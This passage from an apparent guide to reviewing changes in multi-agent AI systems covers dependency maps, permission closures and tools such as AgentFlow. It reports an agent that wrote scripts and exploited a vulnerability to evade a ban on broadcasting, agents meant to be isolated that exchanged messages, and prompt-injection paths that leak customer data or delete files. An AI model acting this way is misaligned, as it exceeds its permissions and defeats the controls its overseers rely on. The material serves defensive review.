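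A change that only takes something away can still be unsafe. If Records loses the right to look up addresses, it might invent one and write it to the notes. The agencies describe a similar failure, in which agents produce false outputs after a partial breakdown and the next agents accept them as true. Removing a permission should therefore get at least the limited check.

Some changes can't wait for a full review. If an attacker is using Notify, staff should cut off Notify's access first and complete the form later. Mundy describes a similar process at plants that run day and night, where staff can make an emergency change after a shortened review and assess it fully at the first opportunity. He says that the shortened review must keep the core of the normal process, and that someone competent to decide must always be available.

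### Changes made together and changes that add up

The problem of the two pumps can arise with agents even when nothing has broken. Suppose one team proposes to drop the approval for lookups of closed accounts, while another proposes to let Notify message customers. The first change alone would let details of closed accounts reach staff without anyone's approval, but the details would stay inside the company. The second alone would let messages go out, but a person would still have to approve each lookup of a closed account. Together, the changes would let details of a closed account leave the company without anyone approving either the lookup or the message.

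Reviewers can't check every combination if many changes are waiting. With $n$ pending changes, each either live or not, there are $2^n - 1$ possible configurations besides the current one, so five changes give 31. If the organisation fixes the order of release, the system passes through only five new configurations, one after each change. However, a fixed order restricts how staff can undo a change. If they withdraw the second change and keep the other four, they create a configuration that nobody has reviewed. They can avoid this by undoing changes in reverse order, or by screening the withdrawal as a new change.

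A release should wait if its approval relied on a safeguard that is temporarily switched off. For example, the company might approve the change to Notify partly because of a daily limit on messages, but engineers might have turned the limit off that week to clear a backlog.

Small changes over several months need a different check. Suppose Notify may send 100 messages a day, and an increase of up to 10% doesn't need a full review. After ten such increases the limit is

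$$100 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 259$$

and every step has passed. The fault lies in comparing each increase only with the current limit. Section 50.59 has the same weakness if an operator judges "minimal" only against the plant as already modified. A second comparison, with the limit at the last full review, solves this. If the total increase may not exceed 20%, the second increase, to 121, calls for a full review.

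Prompt edits can't be added up this way, but twenty edits to Intake's instructions could together turn it into a very different agent. The practical alternative is to do a full review after a set number of edits or a set time. OSHA requires plants to update their hazard analysis at least every five years, which is far too long for agents whose models change several times a year. There is little evidence on the right interval. A company could start with three months and lengthen the interval if the reviews keep finding nothing new.

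These reviews should also compare the approved lists of readers, writers, destinations and authorities with the running system. This can reveal links that appeared without any request, such as another team's agent that has begun to read the case notes. The agencies similarly recommend a trusted registry of agents that staff regularly reconcile with the agents actually running.

### Updates that arrive without a request

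A provider can change a model while the organisation using it changes nothing. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, call this "change nothing, change everything". They interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, and surveyed 80 practitioners. One interviewee said that a new model version can make a whole system better or worse, and that mechanisms built to compensate for the old model's weaknesses can become unnecessary.

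An update that makes a model more capable may also let it get around restrictions that used to hold, even if the update is an improvement on every ordinary task. Another interviewee described an agent in a live system that got around a ban on broadcasting messages. The agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts and found a vulnerability, whereas a weaker model might have given up.

The study shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but it doesn't measure how often updates cause harm. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and all described agents they build themselves. In the survey, 67.9% thought it was effective to separate the durable parts of the software around a model from the parts that only make up for its current weaknesses.

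If the provider allows it, an organisation can fix the version of the model it uses, so that moving to a new version becomes an ordinary request. Otherwise, staff can run the same set of tasks every day and compare the results with those from the last review. If the results clearly differ, staff open a change record, and the limited check follows.

Chance variation complicates the comparison. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees got different scores from two runs with the same model, software and version. Repeated runs help, but rare behaviour is still easy to miss. If an update introduces a harmful action that occurs in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

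$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Sixty test runs have about a 95% chance of showing at least once an action that occurs in 5% of runs, but only about a 45% chance for one that occurs in 1%. More runs cost more, and one interviewee considered a full test after every code change too expensive. Lyu and colleagues report that teams save money by testing with representative subsets and smaller models, which 75.3% of survey respondents rated as effective.

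Daily tests find an update only after it has taken effect, so the company should decide in advance what its agents may do until someone has checked the new model. Notify, for example, could go back to messaging staff only. It also helps to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt. If the messaging service itself rejects outside addresses, a new model can't remove that limit by interpreting its instructions differently. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this kind of enforcement as effective, the highest figure for any of the practices mentioned here.

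### Whether approval makes changes safer

Many software engineers would object that formal approval slows work without preventing failures. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals. It measures how often teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail, and how quickly teams recover. In its 2019 survey of about 1,000 people, those whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

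The first result is weaker than it looks. DORA ranks teams partly by speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so slow approval would lower a team's rank even if it prevented accidents. Causation could also run the other way, since a company with fragile software has more reason to set up a board. The finding about failed changes is harder to dismiss, because approval is meant to prevent failures. But it relies on people's own estimates, and it counts a change as failed only if the change visibly disrupts the service and needs a fix. A change that made Notify send one customer's record to another, without visibly disrupting the service, might well count as a success.

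The 2019 survey also predates today's agents. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people linked AI-assisted development to faster but less stable delivery. This is a reason to doubt that speed and stability always improve together, though the survey didn't test approval rules.

The evidence does count against having a distant committee approve work it doesn't know well. Such a committee probably wouldn't have noticed the missing supports at Flixborough either. The procedure above depends on people who know the agents on either side of the change, and most of its questions take minutes to answer. Speed still matters for safety. Mundy warns that a slow process can delay safety improvements or tempt people to bypass it.

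Mundy notes that successful processes match the seniority of the approver to the remaining risk. The NRC is also trying to concentrate on riskier changes. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in 2026, would let operators use a numerical risk model to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect on the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must have accepted it in an earlier application. Operators would also have to preserve safety margins and independent layers of protection, and the other six criteria would still apply. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

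Companies with agents can't yet copy the numerical part because they lack risk models of comparable quality. They can still match the effort to the kind of change, as in the table. One engineer working alone records the new password, the owners of three agents look at Intake's new instructions, and the change to Notify gets the full review.

Five of the nine changes in the table need a full review, which could be too many for a busy team. Better design can reduce the number. Suppose ordinary software writes each outgoing message from a fixed template, fills in only a case number and one of four statuses, and sends it to the address on the customer's account. Notify would choose only the case, the status and when to send the message. The company would review this design in full once. Later edits to Notify's prompt could still cause a wrong or badly timed message, but they couldn't put a customer's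 private details into it, so a limited check would usually be enough.

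## Mapping agents, tools, permissions and data

In the full review of the proposal to let Notify message customers, the reviewer first asks what could influence those messages and where the information in them comes from. To answer these questions, the reviewer draws a dependency map of the agents and the connections between them.

The easiest place to start is with what the agents share. For each file, database, queue or memory, the reviewer lists which agents can write to it and which can read it. If a store has $w$ writers and $r$ readers, information can take up to $w \times r$ routes through it, but the map needs only $w + r$ edges to show them. The case notes have two writers, Intake and Records, and two readers, Records and Notify. That makes four edges and four routes, one of which takes Records' earlier notes back to Records. If 20 agents all read and write one store, 40 edges represent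 400 routes.

In a small system, the reviewer can collect these lists by hand. For larger systems, programs can build much of the map from source code or logs, and recent tests show where these programs make errors.

### Drawing the map from source code

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the source code of a system of agents, without running it, and draws a graph of the dependencies. AgentFlow covers Python programs that use any of five agent frameworks, which are libraries for creating agents, giving them tools and passing work between them.

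Older methods of analysis follow the functions that a program calls directly, so they miss connections made through frameworks. A developer typically gives an agent a tool by putting the tool's name in a list. No line of the code calls the tool directly. The framework calls it later, if the model selects it.

The example in the paper has two agents that share a memory of their conversations. A research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email if someone approves. AgentFlow maps such a program in three stages:

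1. It extracts facts from the code. It recognises 143 constructs that have a special meaning in the frameworks, and it traces each name back to its definition. When it finds the email tool in the operations agent's list, it looks up the tool's definition and finds that every use requires approval. It stores the results as simple facts, for instance that a certain agent can call a certain tool.
2. It connects each agent to its own parts, such as its model, its prompt and its tools. If a tool requires approval, the approval goes between the agent and the tool.
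3. It connects the agents to one another, through handoffs, messages and any memory that they share.

The graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities, memory states and control policies. Capabilities are mainly tools. Memory states include conversation histories and stored knowledge, and control policies include approvals and permission checks. Three kinds of edge join these nodes:

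- A component edge joins an agent to something the developer built it from, such as its model. It has no direction.
- A control-flow edge shows what can run next, for example when an agent calls a tool or hands its task to another agent.
- A data-flow edge shows where information can travel, for example from an agent into a tool and back.

If agent $a_1$ writes to a store $s$ and agent $a_2$ reads from it, AgentFlow draws the path

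$$a_1 \rightarrow s \rightarrow a_2$$

In the three-agent system, one such path runs from Intake through the case notes to Notify.

The code doesn't determine which tool a model will choose, so the graph includes every route that the code allows. AgentFlow can search the graph for what Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-tool risks. It reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent that can run a sensitive tool and put text into that tool's inputs.

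AgentFlow records permission checks in the code, but none of its six node types represents the account that a tool uses. Anyone reviewing permissions would have to add the account as a seventh type and get its rights from the system that manages the accounts.

Shared stores can also be hidden inside tools. AgentFlow recognises the frameworks' own memory, but it doesn't analyse what happens inside a tool. Suppose Intake saves notes to a database table with one tool, and Notify fetches them from the same table with another. AgentFlow would probably show two unrelated tools. To find the connection, the reviewer has to ask which store each tool uses.

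### How accurate the code map is

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 agent programs from GitHub. They compared AgentFlow with two older tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on a sample of 60 projects. AgentFlow found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Agent-Wiz found 4 nodes and no edges, and Agentic Radar found 2.5 nodes and 2 edges but failed on 29 of the 60 projects. These figures don't show how many of the nodes and edges were correct.

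A second comparison shows why an inventory can't replace a map. Across 100 projects, a tool from Trusera listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents and no links between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items and 1,008 links. From Trusera's list alone, a reviewer could tell that a system contains a certain model but not which agent uses it.

Across all 5,399 programs, AgentFlow's median graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges. The figures for the 60 projects may be smaller because the comparison sorted each tool's output into common categories. The largest graph had 17,678 edges, too many to check by eye. The median analysis took about 14 seconds, so an organisation could redraw its map after every change and review only the differences.

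AgentFlow reported 4,357 prompt-to-tool risks in 238 projects (4.4% of the total). The most common kind, found in 129 projects, let the agent send something externally. The others let it use files, query databases or run commands. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and confirmed 73, which is the best evidence on AgentFlow's accuracy.

In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but AgentFlow had wrongly flagged the tool at the end of it. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators or similarly restricted tools. AgentFlow therefore mapped the connections correctly in 98 of the 100 reports.

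A reviewer should also hesitate before dismissing all 25. The researchers counted a read-only query as a false alarm because it can't damage a database. But Records uses read-only queries to put customers' private details into the case notes, and Notify can pass on anything in those notes. The reviewer should keep such paths on the map and note whether each tool reads, writes or sends data.

The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report against them, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine. If those agents were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 4% to 16%. An agent with powerful tools therefore still needs a manual check if AgentFlow reports nothing. The share of all risks that AgentFlow finds can't be calculated from the two samples, because one consists of reports and the other of agents.

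Most of the nine misses involved code that the developers had written around the framework, such as custom wrappers for running commands, or tools that the program attaches only at run time. This makes the manual check easier to plan, because the reviewer can ask the developers for every custom wrapper, every tool that the program selects at run time and every handoff that bypasses the framework, then add these to the map.

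The results apply to public Python projects, which may differ from a company's internal systems. AgentFlow also excludes finished products such as Claude Code and agents built on low-code or no-code platforms. It probably would not have helped with the ServiceNow agents, whose links came from default settings.

### Maps from running systems

Logs can show connections that the code doesn't. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-layer map called Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. The static layer contains what the agents can use, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The runtime layer follows a particular run from the incoming text through the agent's goal, reasoning and decision to its action and the result.

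Edges between the layers show which tool an action used or which memory the agent read. Other edges join agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks, or share memory or context. To build the map, Li and colleagues first take the static parts from code and configuration files. They then take events from the logs and add recording at points that the logs don't cover, such as when the software assembles the full prompt. Finally, they join everything into one graph.

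The map was tested on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, with four staged attacks. In one, a harmful instruction from outside text entered an agent's long-term memory, and in a later session the agent followed it and deleted files. Someone reading only the later session's log would have seen an agent acting on its own memory, but the map connected the deletion to the outside text.

The test shows that such a map can explain an attack. It gives little indication of how many connections the map would miss in ordinary use, because the researchers staged the attacks and knew what to look for. They also warn that the map will be incomplete if the logs omit memory access or messages between agents.

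Logs also lack any edge that a proposed change would add. Notify has never messaged an outsider, so the reviewer has to take that edge from the proposal or the new version of the code.

Even a complete log doesn't show what an agent relied on. In an example from *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), an agent reads a price, reserves a booking and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the booking fails even though every step ran in the right order. The log contains the steps but not the confirmation's dependence on the price.

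GRADE is a graph that labels each dependency by how the analyst knows about it. An edge is "observed" if the log shows the access, such as an edit to a named file. It is "declared" if the operator added extra recording to capture it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. The crudest assumption is that every step used every earlier one. A run of $n$ steps then has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

dependencies. A run of 20 steps would have 190, whatever the agent did, so the edges would reveal nothing except the length of the run.

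Observed edges were also less useful than expected for predicting failures. Using six collections of logs from coding, database and web tasks, Zhao tested whether the pattern of dependencies helped to predict which runs would fail. He compared the real graphs with rewired ones in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. Before the test, he predicted that the real graphs would do better. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, they showed no clear advantage in any of the six collections. On one set of database tasks, the real graphs scored 0.665 and the rewired ones 0.654, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of coding tasks, the rewired graphs scored slightly higher.

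This result is narrow because the predictions used only four summary numbers for each graph, and the rewiring can't change two of them. It doesn't show that the individual edges were wrong, or that following them from agent to agent is useless. But an observed edge shows only that two steps used the same file or record. If Notify opens a case note before it writes a message, the note may have had no effect on the message. A reviewer should record the evidence for each edge, and test the edges that matter most by altering the shared file or record in a copy of the system.

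*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) maps an agent from its code and configuration files, marking possible weaknesses and any safeguards. It then picks routes from outside input to dangerous operations and runs the agent to see whether each route works.

The researchers tried it on five open-source coding agents. It found 70 routes and confirmed flaws on 44 of them, taking about 40 minutes per agent. The number of weak parts was a poor guide to the number of routes. Goose had 303 parts with possible weaknesses and 12 routes, while Aider had 60 and 19. A reviewer who ranked the agents by weak parts would have checked Goose before Aider, even though Goose had fewer routes.

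The 26 unconfirmed routes may still be unsafe, because a test can miss a flaw on one run and confirm it on the next. Five repeated runs on Aider each confirmed seven or eight flaws. In a separate test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. Lv and colleagues audited each agent alone, so their results don't cover stores that several agents share.

For the three-agent system, the reviewer could map the connections in the proposed version's code and compare the map with recent logs. Connections found only in the code stay on the map, because they may be new or rarely used. If an agent has used a connection that appears in the logs but not on the map, the reviewer needs to find out why.

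### Couplings that the code does not declare

Agents can affect each other through a shared account, usage limit or supplier even if no connection between them appears in the code or logs. Infrastructure researchers face a similar problem with power, water and communications. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's long power crisis as examples of one infrastructure affecting others. They sort the connections between infrastructures into four classes.

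Two infrastructures are physically interdependent if each needs the other's material output, according to article excerpts in a Penn State World Campus course. An infrastructure has a cyber link if it depends on information sent over a network. Infrastructures are geographically linked if one local event can affect several of them. CIPedia's *Geographical Dependency* gives the example of a bridge that carries both telephone and power lines. Any other link is logical, and often works through human decisions.

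Analysts use the classes to describe the links between infrastructures before they assess the risk, and they also record each link's direction. CISA distinguishes one-way from two-way dependencies and notes that power and communications often depend on each other. A paper from the American Statistical Association reports that older simulations worked well for single infrastructures but badly for connected ones, so analysts often dealt with the connections case by case. Los Alamos National Laboratory built several simulation programs to help analysts.

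The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and give less attention to geographic ones, and it argues for including logical links too. A reviewer of agents could easily make a similar mistake by tracing data and overlooking people's habits, which are much harder to trace.

The classes can help generate questions about agents, although they fit only loosely. For example, agents produce nothing material, so the closest equivalent to a physical link is a limited resource that several agents consume.

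| Class | Question about the agents | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | What limited supply do they share? | Usage limits and bills |
| Cyber | Whose information do they rely on, including stored copies? | Settings of tools and caches |
| Geographic | What single service, place or account do they all need? | Hosting contracts and the list of accounts |
| Logical | Which people, rules or habits connect them? | Interviews with staff |

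Rinaldi and his co-authors acknowledge that the four classes overlap. A coupling's class doesn't matter much, as long as one of the questions reveals the coupling.

Suppose all three agents use models from one provider, and the company's contract caps requests per hour. If a customer's faulty mail program sends thousands of emails, Intake may use up the hour's requests. At present that would delay Notify's messages to staff, and after the change it would also leave customers waiting.

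A cache is a temporary copy that saves fetching the same data again. Suppose the query tool caches customer records for an hour. A customer corrects an email address, but Records gets the old one from the cache and writes it to the notes. Today a member of staff might notice the error, but after the change Notify could send the customer's details to an address that now belongs to someone else. The reviewer should ask how old each piece of data can be when an agent uses it.

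Shared credentials are harder to find in code, which often contains only a placeholder that the system fills in when the program starts. Suppose Records logs in to the database with the same account as a monthly billing report. If the report needs payment histories and someone gives the account access to them, Records gains access too. If staff disable the account because they suspect an attack on Records, they also stop the report. The reviewer can find such links by listing every program that uses each account.

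Agents that have nothing else in common may still share a model provider. An outage can stop all of them, and an update can change all of them on the same day. If the new model is more easily misled by instructions hidden in an email, Intake and Records may both become vulnerable. The map should show the provider and exact model behind each agent, so a later step can estimate how likely the agents are to fail together.

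A reviewer also cannot assume that agents are separate because someone designed them to be. In an August 2026 report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged messages (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The reviewer should record the evidence for any claim of isolation, just as for any edge.

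The logical links in the three-agent system come from staff. When Notify sends them a message about a case, they read it, decide what the customer needs to know and write to the customer themselves. No rule requires them to check the message for mistakes or private details, and no document describes this step as a safeguard. A reviewer would learn about it only by asking staff how they work.

### The three-agent map before and after the change

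The table lists the edges in the company's map, including the shared quota, the cache and the shared account from the examples above. The emails are untrusted input, meaning text that outsiders can influence and an agent may read as instructions.

| Edge | What it carries | Evidence | Today | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers → Intake | Emails (untrusted input) | Code and logs | Yes | Yes, now including replies to Notify |
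| Intake → case notes | Summaries of emails | Code and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Case notes → Records | Requests for customer data | Code and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Records → customer database | Queries; a person approves those about closed accounts | Code and approval settings | Yes | Yes |
| Customer database → Records | Customer records, up to an hour old | Logs and cache settings | Yes | Yes |
| Database account → Records and billing report | The right to read customer records | List of accounts | Yes | Yes |
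| Records → case notes | Results of queries | Code and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Case notes → Notify | Summaries and query results | Code and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Notify → staff | Messages about cases | Code and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Staff → customers | Updates written by a person | Interviews | Yes | No longer for routine updates |
| Notify → outside addresses | Messages that nobody has read first | Proposal | No | Yes |
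| Model provider → all three agents | Model responses, within one hourly quota | Contract | Yes | Yes |

The proposal lists only one new edge, from Notify to outside addresses. The map shows two further effects. Staff no longer read routine updates before customers get them, so the change removes a check that nobody had recorded. Customers can also reply to Notify's messages, which creates a loop. A reply goes to Intake, Intake adds it to the notes, and Notify may answer it. If a customer's mail program sends automatic replies, the loop could continue without anyone taking part.

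Next the reviewer marks the part of the map that the change can affect. From the new edge, the reviewer follows the arrows backwards to everything that can influence Notify's messages: the case notes, Intake, Records, the database, its account and the customers who write in. Following the arrows forwards leads to people outside the company and, through their replies, back to Intake. Both directions are necessary. The certification of MCAS, for example, followed only the effects of the change and left out the sensors that affected it.

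The search reaches almost everything in this small system, but in a large one the reviewer has to decide which edges to follow. Suppose the company also has an agent that orders office supplies, with its own account and files but the same model provider. If the reviewer follows the provider's edge, the review will include the supplies agent and every other agent that uses the provider. If the reviewer ignores that edge, the map won't show that a busy day for the supplies agent could use up Notify's quota.

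A reasonable compromise is to treat two kinds of edges separately. Edges that carry data, instructions or rights can combine into new abilities, so the reviewer traces every path they form and uses that part of the map to check combined permissions. A shared quota or provider can't by itself give the supplies agent access to customer records, so the reviewer keeps those edges in a second list, used to estimate dependent failures.

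Each edge that came from an interview or a contract needs an owner and a date. A program can redraw the code map in seconds, but the new map won't show that staff have stopped reading Notify's messages carefully or that the company has signed a contract with a lower quota.

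## Checking what combined permissions make possible

The edges on the dependency map show what each agent can do in one step, but harm often requires several abilities combined. To find these combinations, the reviewer turns the edges that carry data, instructions or rights into a list of capabilities, which are things that someone or something in the system can do. The closure is everything these capabilities make possible together.

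The calculation needs a list of starting capabilities, a list of rules and a list of outcomes that the company forbids. Each rule has one or more conditions and a result that follows when all the conditions hold. A program finds every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to the list of capabilities, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing. If $A$ is the starting set and each rule $(S, v)$ has conditions $S$ and result $v$, the program computes

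$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : (S, v) \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\}$$

The final set is the closure, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. The system fails the check if its closure contains a forbidden outcome.

### The closure for the three agents

Before the change, the map gives six starting capabilities:

- Outsiders can email Intake.
- Intake can write to the case notes.
- Records can read the notes.
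- Records can query the customer database.
- Records can write to the notes.
- Notify can read the notes.

The proposal adds a seventh, that Notify can message outside addresses. The reviewer writes five rules.

| Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders can email Intake; Intake can write to the notes | Outside text can reach the notes |
| 2 | Records can query the database; Records can write to the notes | Customer records can reach the notes |
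| 3 | Notify can read the notes; Notify can message outside addresses | The contents of the notes can leave the company |
| 4 | Outside text can reach the notes; Records can read the notes; Records can query the database | An outsider can influence which records the agent looks up |
| 5 | Outside text can reach the notes; customer records can reach the notes; the contents of the notes can leave the company | An outsider can make customer records leave the company (forbidden) |

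Before the change, the first pass applies rules 1 and 2, the second applies rule 4, and the third adds nothing. The closure has nine capabilities, none of them forbidden. Two of the three conditions of rule 5 already hold.

With the new permission, the first pass also applies rule 3. The second pass applies rules 4 and 5, and the forbidden outcome appears. The closure now has twelve capabilities, but the reviewer needs to read only the new ones:

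$$\mathrm{cl}(A_{\text{after}}) \setminus \mathrm{cl}(A_{\text{before}})$$

There are three: Notify's permission, the notes' route out of the company, and the leak. If a change also alters the rules, the program uses the old rules for the first closure and the new rules for the second.

This shortcut works only if someone has reviewed the earlier closure. The result of rule 4 is in both closures, so the comparison leaves it out, even though a stranger can already influence which customers an agent looks up. The company should read the whole closure once and decide which parts it accepts.

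*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a fast way to do the calculation. The program keeps a counter of unmet conditions for each rule. When it adds a capability, it lowers the counter of every rule that requires that capability. When a counter reaches zero, the program adds that rule's result. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules of at most $k$ conditions each, the work grows in proportion to $n + mk$. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four conditions would take roughly 21,000 small steps.

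The counters are also useful between reviews. Before the change, the counter for rule 5 is at one. The company could list every forbidden outcome that is one condition away, and so know in advance which new capabilities to refuse or examine closely.

### Two agents that are safe only while apart

Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, uses closures to prove that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. His proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, and one rule, by which $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give the forbidden $f$. One agent holds $u_1$ and the other holds $u_2$:

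$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

The proof depends on the rule requiring more than one condition at once. If every rule had a single condition, one agent alone could reach anything that two could reach together, and separate reviews would be enough as long as each reviewer applied every rule. In practice reviewers rarely do, so separate reviews can also miss chains of single-condition rules, which the theorem doesn't cover.

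Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He also accepts that an ordinary graph can express the same rule with an added "AND-node", which stands for $u_1$ and $u_2$ holding at once. A company that already has its map in a graph program can therefore keep it, as long as the search passes through an AND-node only when all its conditions hold.

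Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one joint condition in 42.6% of them (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench). Most joint conditions are harmless, like the one in his travel-booking example, where an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure therefore shows how often a map without joint conditions would be wrong, but it is little help in estimating how often combining agents creates a danger.

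The count is also uncertain. For ToolBench, a program inferred the joint conditions. Two people who labelled a tenth of those records agreed well with each other, but that doesn't show that the program was right. Spera acknowledges that the program may have counted too many or too few, and checks on two further benchmarks were still pending. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), gives the same 42.6% for sessions in a telecom company's system with 12 capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the first account.

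The follow-up also contains an instructive mistake. Spera says that a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe but together break a security standard for card payments, because the forbidden outcome needs one capability from each. But under the rules he lists for the same system, the payment agent can derive the billing capability from one it already has, so it can reach the forbidden outcome alone. It looks safe only if the reader checks its starting capabilities without computing the closure.

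Reviewers shouldn't rely on another of Spera's claims, that an agent gets diminishing returns from added capabilities. In his own three-capability example, adding only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ to an empty set yields one capability, while adding both yields three. Two small permissions can therefore allow more together than the sum of what each allows alone. The mistake doesn't affect the proof about the two agents.

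Spera's follow-up proves that the basic calculation is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, which database researchers have studied for decades as a language for deriving facts from rules. A company can compute closures with existing Datalog software. Spera says a provisional patent covers his methods, so a company might want legal advice before selling a product based on his version.

### Writing a complete list of rules

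A closure can't include a path if a rule the path depends on is missing. The reviewer who filled in the form for Meta's Agents Rule of Two assumed that the case notes were internal, and so would have left out rule 1. The closure would then have contained no leak.

General rules make such omissions less likely. Datalog allows a rule to use variables in place of particular agents and stores:

$$\text{writes}(x, s) \wedge \text{reads}(y, s) \wedge \text{outsideText}(x) \Rightarrow \text{outsideText}(y)$$

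If outside text can reach agent $x$, $x$ can write to store $s$, and agent $y$ can read $s$, then outside text can reach $y$. A program can apply this rule to every agent and store on the map, so nobody has to decide which stores count as internal. The reviewer still has to list who can write to each store, including people and programs outside the company.

Adding a rule or a capability can only enlarge the closure, so a reviewer who is unsure whether a rule holds can include it and risk a false alarm. For the same reason, a safeguard can't be represented as something that blocks a rule, so the reviewer lists what becomes possible without the safeguard. For example, dropping the approval for lookups of closed accounts adds the capability "Records can look up closed accounts without consent".

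When a change removes a permission, the program should recompute the closure from the beginning, and the reviewer should account for data the agent has already copied. If Records loses access to the database today, yesterday's results are still in the notes, so the starting capabilities should include "The notes contain customer records".

### Older work on how rights spread

Researchers studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when many users began to share one computer. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) thought that an owner should at least be able to tell whether a right could later leak to an unauthorised person before giving it to someone. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For instance, a file's owner can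 give another user the right to read it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the owner's question for every system of this kind. Their proof uses a set of commands to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a row in the table, and rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step. A certain right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine.

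The closure avoids this problem because its list of capabilities is fixed and the calculation never removes one. Both restrictions matter. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, note that the question remains undecidable even if rights can only be added. Harrison and colleagues showed that it becomes decidable if commands can't create new users or objects, but the calculation can still take impractically long.

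When agents can create other agents, accounts or tools, the list of capabilities is no longer fixed. The reviewer can keep the list finite by treating all the agents that Records might create as a single agent with every right that any of them could receive, though this may cause false alarms.

Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which every command makes only one change. They considered these systems unrealistic because a single command couldn't both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its analysis of this special case. Neither error is in the Turing machine proof.

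In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more practical system, now known as the take-grant model. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, the time needed to check their system grows only in proportion to its size. An agent with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and one with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. If all the agents cooperate, a right can pass along any chain of take and grant links, whichever way the links point, so the reviewer only has to look for a chain. It is sensible to assume this cooperation as the worst case, since the agents might follow planted instructions.

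Permissions can combine even without any transfer of rights. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen, using Android apps as examples. In a confused deputy attack, an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location by exploiting the system's settings app, which has that permission. In a colluding attack, one app reads a user's email credentials and passes them to another that has internet access. The attack on ServiceNow's agents was a confused deputy attack, because the text in the ticket got them to act with an administrator's rights. A closure therefore needs rules about who can influence an agent, such as rule 4, as well as rules about what the agent may do.

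Accounting departments have long used a simpler check called separation of duties. For example, an employee who can both add a supplier and approve payments could pay a fake company, so the two rights should belong to different people. Auditors keep a table of conflicting rights, and software compares it with each employee's rights. Each entry is like a closure rule that has a forbidden result and usually two conditions.

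Splitting duties between two employees protects against fraud because two people are less likely to commit it together than one is alone. Agents that read the same notes offer less protection, because one planted instruction could reach both. If one agent can add suppliers and another can approve payments, the reviewer should check them as if one employee held both rights, unless nothing connects the agents.

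### Two quick tests

Many teams won't have time to write a full set of rules for every agent. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a short test, which is to check whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three may be able to make it send out the data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from later that year, is similar, but its third property also includes any change of state. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties only under supervision.

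Each of the three agents passes both tests on its own if the reviewer treats the notes as internal. The two tests give different results for the group as a whole.

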